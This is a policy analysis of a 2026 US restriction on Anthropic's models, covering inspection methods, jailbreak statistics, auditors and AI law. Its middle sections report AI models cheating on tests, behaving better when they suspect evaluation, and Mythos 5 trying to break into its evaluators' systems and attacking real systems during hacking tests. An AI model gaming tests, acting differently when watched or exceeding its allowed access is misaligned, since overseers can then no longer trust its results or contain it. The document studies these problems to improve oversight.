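This does not abolish the standard of reasonable care. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that careless security could break the law. It objected to turning a general standard into a command to one company, enforced by penalties. A law requiring all developers to take reasonable care differs in the same way from a letter demanding that one developer fix its model.

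### How far this reaches national-security orders

The fair notice doctrine would not have helped Anthropic much in June, mainly because the part of Lutnick's letter that carried penalties was clear enough to obey. Anthropic did not know what would end the restriction, but the doctrine only protects people from punishment for disobeying unclear commands. LabMD also binds federal courts in only three states, and it concerned the FTC's powers.

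By contrast, the October directive's instruction to "implement concrete safeguards" is much like the order in LabMD, but the task force stated no penalties, so a company has no punishment to contest. A fair-notice challenge would become much stronger if the government fined a developer for not following the instruction.

A government can protect its intelligence sources and still give a company some account of what is wrong, as a 2014 ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington shows. Citing national security, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind the order and respond to it, although the classified evidence could stay secret. A court might treat a new licence requirement differently, because Ralls had lost property it already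 owned.

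## How an unclear demand complicates checking

Even if Anthropic guessed correctly in June what officials wanted, someone still had to check whether it had met the demand. The aim of a demand determines what an inspector should examine. An inspector who doesn't know the aim will probably run whichever test is familiar, and officials may then treat a passing result as proof that the model is "safe".

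### Five kinds of inspection

To check a capability limit, testers need the model with its safeguards off and enough time for thorough elicitation. Their evidence is test scores and, if the model was altered to remove a subject, how quickly it relearns that subject. NIST (2026) says developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose. A report on such a copy describes what the model can do, but not what the public can get out of it.

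To test misuse safeguards, by contrast, red-teamers need the product exactly as customers get it, with every safeguard switched on. They record which attacks they tried, how long they spent and what they obtained.

Inspectors can check weight security without prompting the model. Penetration testers try to break into the network and reach the weights, or a dummy file stored beside them, while auditors examine the machines, the buildings and the arrangements with cloud companies. The useful results are how far the testers got and how soon anyone noticed.

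The evidence on insider risk is in access lists, approval records, vetting files and logs. Much of this material is private, so employees have good reason to ask who will read it. An auditor can also submit an improper request to copy the weights and see whether the second approver refuses it.

Checking how a model behaves requires behavioural tests, which give it a realistic task and a chance to do something it isn't allowed to do, and records of what it has done in actual use.

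Most of these inspections show nothing about the other kinds of demand:

| Inspection | Capability | Misuse safeguards | Weight security | Insider risk | Model conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation test, protections off | Main evidence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Something, if the model oversteps during the test |
| Red-teaming of the public product | A success shows the ability is there, a failure shows nothing | Main evidence | Nothing | Nothing | Little |
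| Penetration test and security audit | Nothing | Nothing | Main evidence | Something, if testers start from an employee's account | Nothing |
| Audit of staff, access and logs | Nothing | Little, beyond who can switch them off | Little, beyond who can copy the files | Main evidence | Little, unless the logs record overreach |
| Behavioural tests and incident records | Something, since the model can do whatever it did | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Main evidence |

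The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 is the best-known exception. The institute set out to measure the model's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards off, and also learned about its conduct when the model went beyond the test's scope. The institute describes another cyber test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert.

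Cheating of this kind also inflates the capability score, because the model gets credit for tasks it did not solve. The institute built a monitor to detect the cheating, but treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound.

These exceptions can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If a model stays within bounds during a hacking test, that is weak evidence of good conduct, because the test may have given it few opportunities to overstep them.

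### The classifier that answered the June jailbreak

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. This is good evidence that someone who copies Amazon's technique will now almost always fail. Anthropic adds that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. That claim depends on someone's judgment of how much detail is enough.

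It is much weaker evidence for anything broader. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* argues that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing against undiscovered ones. That may be slightly too harsh, because a classifier will often catch attacks similar to its training examples. But Anthropic did not publish a test of how different an attack must be to get through.

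The block rate also means little without the false alarm rate, so an inspector needs both, measured on the same version of the classifier. The false alarm rate rose with the new classifier, but Anthropic's announcement did not include the size of the increase. This rate is harder for an outsider to check than the block rate, because measuring it requires a large sample of ordinary requests, which only the developer has.

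CAISI's involvement makes the result more credible, because Anthropic had a strong interest in a result that would get its product back. But the published account of CAISI's verdict, that the old and new safeguards are both "extraordinarily strong", comes from Anthropic. It omits how long the testers spent, what they tried and what they would have counted as a failure.

If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, then CAISI's test did not distinguish the product that Commerce took off the market on 12 June from the one it allowed back on 30 June. Officials must have been satisfied by the patch to one technique, or by something the test didn't measure. Another developer could not tell from this what it would have to pass.

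### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a red team attacks a model 300 times and never succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. A success rate above 1% would therefore produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

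| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Small differences in a reported figure can greatly change how much testing is needed to check it. CyberScoop gave the classifier's block rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic wrote "over 99%". Testers would need about 300 attempts without getting past the classifier to support Anthropic's figure, and about 3,000 to support CyberScoop's.

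A bigger difficulty is that the calculation covers only attacks like the ones the team tried. If one method in 10,000 defeats the safeguards completely, a team that tests 300 methods chosen at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it will keep using it and succeed nearly every time. The team's arithmetic was correct, but its result doesn't apply to an attacker who has stopped choosing methods at random.

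Fable 5's bug bounty drew roughly 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, which by the same formula would put the success rate below 0.003%. Yet the UK institute's testers made progress towards one in a short trial, presumably because they were more skilled than most of the bounty's participants. The number of attempts is therefore less informative than who made them and how long they worked.

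Inspectors can disprove the claim that a model has no jailbreaks by finding one, but they can't prove it, however many attacks fail. If officials refuse to lift an order until the model has no jailbreaks, no inspector will ever be able to certify that the company has complied. The same is true of a promise that no spy can steal the weights. An inspector can certify a narrower claim, such as that five experienced red-teamers spent 200 hours trying to get help with ransomware from the model and failed.

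### Models that suspect a test

Testing has a further problem when a model can recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the weakening has come faster than they anticipated.

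A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude that, it may not behave differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

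In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one environment, and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real and general, tests will make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is.

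*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that misinterprets the purpose of a test may therefore fail it, even if it handles the same task properly in real use.

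Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, so inspectors don't know which way to adjust its results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK institute's researchers reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

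Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better in these situations. The improvement might come from better training or from a stronger suspicion of being watched. A company that has to "ensure" an incident doesn't recur could present the better result in good faith, and an official could not tell which explanation was right.

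A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of conduct most, and also affects capability tests if the model underperforms on purpose. It should matter less for tests of a classifier, which is a separate system, and it makes no difference to a penetration test. Staff may behave unusually well if they know auditors are coming, but auditors can avoid this by arriving unannounced. Testing a model without its knowledge is harder, because the test has to resemble ordinary work closely enough that the model doesn't detect it.

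The alternative is to study what models have done in real use, but this depends on finding the right records. Anthropic's first search for hacking tests that had reached the open internet covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed some, including one with a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while preparing files for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. This is one of the better arguments for outside review, since preparing for it revealed the gap before METR had to find anything.

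### Government inspectors and their limits

CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is the obvious body to check compliance with an American order. It gets $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

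CAISI is widely thought to have a small staff that includes some of the best technical people in Washington. The published documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, credits the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported findings privately.

More money would help with some kinds of checking. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress provide at least $84 million a year, and FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has sought to raise the figure to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House budget ceiling currently limits such bills to $20 million.

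But a larger CAISI would still mainly test models. The remit NIST publishes covers evaluating capabilities, finding security weaknesses in foreign systems, and producing guidelines and voluntary standards. It does not mention inspecting an American developer's network or staff. Those checks need people who know how to attack data centres or investigate staff. If Commerce had wanted proof in June that weight security had improved, its own testing centre could not have supplied it without help.

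The NSA has that kind of expertise, but its role under the June executive order is to test how strong a model's cyber abilities are. It also has intelligence work to do and presumably cannot spare many of its best hackers to examine commercial products. A developer, particularly one with foreign customers to reassure, might hesitate to invite a spy agency into its network.

### Secret results

The NSA's tests are classified, and its director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). A company could therefore be restricted because of a test result it is not allowed to see. In the same letter, Budd's office objected to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Those reports first appeared three days before the order to Anthropic.

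In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings. NIST still posts draft guidance from the centre and items on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but there is no official account of how the leading American models perform.

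Secrecy is much easier to justify for test methods and examples than for overall results. A detailed report on a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it, and a list of what a model can do to a power grid could help someone planning an attack. But an agency can publish which safeguards it tested, for how long and with what overall result without helping an attacker much. Without even that information, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own summary of CAISI's assessment.

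### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested. Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards that CAISI praised in June, for both biology and cybersecurity. These changes may be good, but the June assessment doesn't cover them.

An update makes only some test results out of date. A new classifier requires new red-teaming and a new count of false alarms, but it doesn't change the weights, so an elicitation test done with protections off is still valid. A newly trained model requires all the tests of the model and its safeguards, but an audit of the network that holds it may remain valid for months. If a demand doesn't specify whether it concerns capability limits, misuse safeguards, weight security or insider risk, nobody can say which updates should trigger a new inspection. Repeating every check after each update would be cautious, but it would overwhelm a small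 agency.

Inspectors also can't count on getting each version. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute's testers, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute was short of capacity at the time. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident with Mythos 5. It could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring in place. Published accounts don't establish that the pause influenced Anthropic's decision.

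### Proposals for private auditors

Many people now want private firms to do some of this work. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting private bodies certify AI models and giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a more demanding scheme in which independent auditors would examine a whole company rather than one model. The auditors would have deep access to the company's systems, update their findings as its risks changed, and state how much assurance each audit provided.

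Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would have CAISI license the auditors. Transformer notes that developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a measure requiring outside reviews. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place independent evaluators inside the labs, where they could presumably see a new version before its release.

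Supporters often compare these auditors to accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects them to act like financial accounting firms, investigating and verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. The comparison works well for weight security and insider risk, where an auditor can check whether a company really requires two people to approve copying the weights. It works less well for safeguards and conduct, because accountants have detailed rules on what counts as income, while the AI industry has no agreed rule on how many hours a classifier should withstand an expert's attacks.

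A related objection is that audits will always lag behind AI development. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for tests of models, especially now that models can detect when they are being tested, but less so for checks of badge locks and access lists.

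An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may also be lenient, because failing its clients could lose it their business. This incentive is stronger where a certificate also protects the client in court. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives. For example, a public body could assign auditors and collect the fees, although it would need enough expertise of its own to tell a good auditor from a lenient one.

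Auditors with deep access to models, logs and security plans also add to the insider risk they are meant to check. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April included contractors. Most audits can avoid this added risk by matching access to the kind of inspection. A red-teamer doesn't need to see the network plan, and a penetration tester doesn't need a model with its safeguards off, but an auditor told to check "safety" in general has a reason to ask for both.

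Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the leading American developers have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, the companies will choose their auditors before they settle the standards, so a firm that is good at attacking classifiers may end up having to inspect data centres.

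## How existing rules word each kind

Auditors who start work before the industry settles its standards will still need criteria for assessing developers, and existing law is the obvious source. Legislators in Brussels, California and New York had put most of the distinctions in writing before the June order, and Illinois followed in July. Their texts are far clearer than Lutnick's letter about what a developer has to protect, but much vaguer about how strong that protection has to be.

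Only two of these laws bind developers today. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its main duties don't apply until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is in force but offers developers only a voluntary scheme. In June, Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

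### The texts side by side

The three state laws share a row here because they use almost the same words.

| Law | Capability limit | Misuse safeguard | Weight security | Insider-risk control | Model conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not named, but one possible way to mitigate "systemic risk" | Not named, but covered by the same general duty | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Not named | Not named, but covered by the same general duty |
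| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Filtering training data, as one option | Filtering requests and answers, training refusals | Protection against theft by attackers the developer specifies | Insiders must be among those attackers | Loss of control is a risk to assess |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois audit law | Thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", with no duty to reduce them | "Applying mitigations" | "Secure unreleased model weights" | "Internal or external parties" | A model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" |
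| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A classified "threshold" for cyber capabilities, which opens a voluntary review | Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers | "Theft by adversaries", as a policy aim only | "Insider-risk" terms for the government's early access | Not named |

The state wording is from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian law. A developer that writes one plan covering California's list has covered the subjects on the other two states' lists. On how to divide up the kinds of demand, at least, the texts support Davis Wright Tremaine's view that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, instead warns of fifty different regimes, a version of the common complaint that state legislation creates a patchwork.

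Under these laws, the developer measures what a model can do, and a high result leads to additional duties. None of the laws directly requires the developer to make the model less capable.

Insider risk gets very little space. The state laws require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan covering ten subjects. One subject is how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That would cover an engineer who copies the weights or tampers with them. A separate item on internal use might cover an employee who uses an internal model to plan an attack. Probably neither item would cover an employee who switches off a classifier or hides a recorder in a conference room.

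The word "unreleased" is also awkward for a hosted model. Anthropic has released Fable 5 as a product but has never released its weights. The sensible reading is that the clause protects those weights, because "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the product.

### The EU Code's two headings

The AI Act itself is brief about the extra duties for makers of models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. As Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises them, makers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The Act therefore gives cybersecurity its own duty and covers capability limits, misuse safeguards and model conduct under the general duty to mitigate risks.

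The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail for companies that choose to sign it. It separates safety mitigations from security mitigations. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. Security mitigations cover theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders. If an official asked a signatory for better "safety mitigations", the request would exclude stronger protection of the weights, but the company could still meet it by either removing more knowledge from the model or improving a classifier.

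The Code's most useful clause requires a signatory to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. A bare instruction to "secure the weights" does not give this information. The signatory must also consider other likely attackers, but the Code does not set a fixed level of protection against foreign intelligence services, the attackers Lutnick's letter was about.

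The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, though this depends on somebody comparing the two models fairly. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The state laws do set a numerical threshold. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its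 developer or user.

So the definition covers help that a model gives a user with weapons, but it covers hacking only when the model acts more or less unsupervised. Suppose a criminal got Fable 5 to find flaws in a bank's software, then directed the attack personally and caused $2 billion in damage. The damage is twice the threshold, but the case seems to fall outside the definition because a person was in charge throughout. If the same criminal used a universal jailbreak to start one of Mythos's autonomous attacks and walked away, the definition would cover the attack. Amazon's researchers used several manual steps in June, so their work is much closer to the first case.

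The definition also excludes information that people can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This is a test of added capability, but it leaves out comparison with other AI models, which Anthropic relied on in June. The standard therefore does not loosen when somebody releases a better model, even one that anyone can download.

### Standards that developers set for themselves

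Each large developer publishes a framework that sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the mitigations it will apply when a model crosses them. It then has to comply with that framework. The threshold in the definition does not specify when a developer should act.

Californian law now makes voluntary commitments enforceable if a large developer includes them in its published framework. A critic on LessWrong argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its security commitments, which was an accusation that the company had broken its word. A large developer that fails to keep a commitment in its framework now also breaks the law.

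It also favours developers that promise less. Suppose the same criminal gang steals the weights of two developers. One had promised that its security would withstand organised crime, so it has probably broken its framework. The other had promised only to encrypt its files and review access every year, and if it did both, it may have complied fully. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

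Publication is supposed to discourage this, because customers and journalists can compare developers' promises. It works less well for weight security than for most other subjects, since a developer may redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets if published. The developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's text is slightly stricter. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's financial regulator can also write further rules. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version of the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls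 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, which specifies the subjects but leaves the level of protection to the developer.

Illinois requires the strongest proof of compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, explains its methods and reports any material departure from the requirements. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up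 to $3 million for later violations.

An auditor can establish in this way that a company does what it promised, but the promise may still be too weak. The bill's test of the auditor's competence raises another problem. The audit firm needs experience of working with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". Someone who has spent years testing classifiers clearly qualifies as such an expert, but the framework also covers protection of the weights, which takes a specialist in network security. The bill requires general competence to perform the audit, so a careful developer would hire both kinds of specialist.

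### The "critical safety incident"

All three states use the word "safety" for several kinds of failure at once in their reporting rules. A "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
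- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The list mixes weight security, misuse and model conduct, but the mixing does little harm because each item describes a separate event, and a developer can go through them one by one. The word "safety" causes trouble when it appears in a rule without specific items like these.

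The list also leaves out a lot. If a foreign intelligence service stole all of Mythos 5's weights but hurt nobody with them, Anthropic would apparently have no duty to report the theft under these clauses. Claude's visa applications and its intrusions into real systems during hacking tests would not count either, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The White House's October directive, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers "incidents" of every sort without defining them.

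The state laws do specify when the reporting period starts. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

### The voluntary review of 2 June

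President Trump's executive order never uses the word "safety". It contains a more exact capability test than any of the statutes, but the threshold is classified, and developers cannot read it. The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

The order, as the White House published it, lets developers make the government's early access to a model subject to "insider-risk" protections, along with confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. This clause is meant to keep the model safe during the government's review, and the order does not tell developers to guard against their own staff. Its section on misuse directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and sets no requirements for developers' classifiers.

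Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Three days after the signing, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* that OpenAI had already said it would take part. Participating companies give access and receive an assessment. The order sets no passing result because it does not make release depend on one.

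### What the EU's AI Office can order

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which has powers that no American state has given its regulators. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can then request that a developer comply with certain duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders because they are backed by fines, which Christoph says can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

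The AI Office can request that a company mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Its separate power to request compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the developer's representative in Europe. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity. If the AI Office thinks a company's weights are badly guarded, it may therefore have to evaluate the model before it can formally request better protection.

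The AI Office must be fairly specific when it requests access to a model for evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the decision requesting access to specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can extend to the weights and the computers that host them, so the AI Office could inspect weight security as well as test the model.

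One clause lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which could make insider risk harder to manage. Switching it off keeps the developer from watching the test, but companies also use logs to notice when someone with authorised access is copying files. The regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and outside experts must follow security protocols. Even so, a developer would be right to ask for some other record of who accessed the weights.

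A company facing a restriction or recall is protected mainly by the procedural rights described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which come from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how it can appeal. Unless the matter is too urgent, it must also hear the company first and give it at least ten working days to respond. In June, Anthropic got no exact grounds, appeal information or chance to respond beforehand.

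The Commission can also act quickly, keeping a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the June order, though the Commission would at least have to connect its action to a breach of the Act. But failure to mitigate systemic risk is so broad a breach that the developer would depend on the stated grounds to learn what was wrong.

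Developers also have a clearer route to a settlement than Anthropic had. During talks, a developer can offer specific measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises but kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

So far, the AI Office has used the mildest of these powers. The European Commission calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough. In early September it sent its first formal requests for information. Nemko Digital reports that they asked selected developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor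 use after release. The requests ask about weight security and misuse separately, so a company can pass the questions to different teams. A second set of requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

Published accounts from September mention no request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's AI Office may also struggle to do much at once, because 40 of its staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

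### Reading Chinese rules

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an English translator has to choose one, and the choice can suggest a distinction that the original does not make. Some translations of the title of China's 2024 requirements for generative AI services use "safety" and others use "security". The requirements include screening training data and answers for politically forbidden content, which few English-speaking engineers would expect either word to cover.

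Chinese drafters can be more exact by adding a word, as in "network *anquan*" or "data *anquan*". When they don't, a reader can tell which kind of rule it is from the measure itself rather than the English label. A rule about who may copy files concerns weight security or insider risk, and a rule about refusing certain questions is a misuse safeguard.

### Plans rather than results

According to Just Security, the main gap in the European rules is that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much a company must reduce the risk, by what means, or how the reduction will be measured. The article makes a similar criticism of California and New York, whose laws require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release.

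The events of June 2026 are a fair test of this. Anthropic had said it could not rule jailbreaks out, so Amazon's jailbreak did not obviously break any promise the company had made, and a Californian official who shared the White House's alarm would have found no obvious violation to pursue. People who think the jailbreak was minor will consider this the right outcome, while those who think the model was too dangerous to sell will conclude that the law doesn't address the most important question.

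Requiring developers to write plans that state their standards, and punishing them for ignoring those standards, is a reasonable way to start. If legislators had set the standards themselves, they would have had to choose how many hours a classifier must withstand expert attack, and any number they chose in 2025 would look arbitrary by now.

The excuse is weaker for weight security and insider risk. RAND published its five levels of attacker in 2024, and testers can already try to reach the weights or get an improper request approved. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level or pass such a test. The EU's Code comes closest, because signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, and an inspector can check whether those attackers would get in.

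## Writing a precise demand

Existing laws let developers set most of the standard, so an official who wants a particular result has to write most of the demand from scratch. The best guide to what the demand should contain is what people could not find out in June about the order against Anthropic. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions about that order in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026).

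### The twelve questions

Three of the questions are about legal authority. The members wanted to know which laws Lutnick relied on, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in one of them, and whether other developers would get similar letters. The other nine ask for things that a well-written demand would already have contained:

| Part of a demand | What it should state | Where Congress asked about it |
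|---|---|---|
| Kind of safety | Capability, safeguards, weights, insiders or model conduct | Nowhere directly |
| Attacker or failure feared | Who might do what | Question 3, on the factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use |
| Models and versions | Which products the demand covers, and whether a repaired version counts | Question 5, on whether other models have the same capability |
| Threshold | The result that would be good enough | Question 5, on whether Commerce judged all models by the same standard |
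| Test and tester | How someone will measure the result, and who | Question 4, on the evaluations behind the order and who prepared them |
| Deadline | When the company must finish and when officials must answer | Questions 6, 7, 9 and 10, on when officials first raised the concern and when they would decide |
| Interim measures | What the company must do in the meantime | Question 7, on whether officials first asked for a voluntary pause or repair |
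| Exit condition | The fact that ends the restriction, and who decides that it is met | Questions 8 to 11 |

The members never asked which kind of safety Lutnick wanted. In one question they asked about a "capability of concern", which suggests a capability limit. In another they asked whether Anthropic had a chance to "remedy any issues", which sounds more like a safeguard. Full answers to all twelve questions would probably have revealed the aim, but stating it first would have been much quicker.

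Specifying which models and versions a demand covers takes more care than it seems to. Lutnick named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and adding a new classifier does not change the weights of either. A Fable 5 repaired this way was therefore presumably still covered, and Anthropic could not end the restriction just by releasing it.

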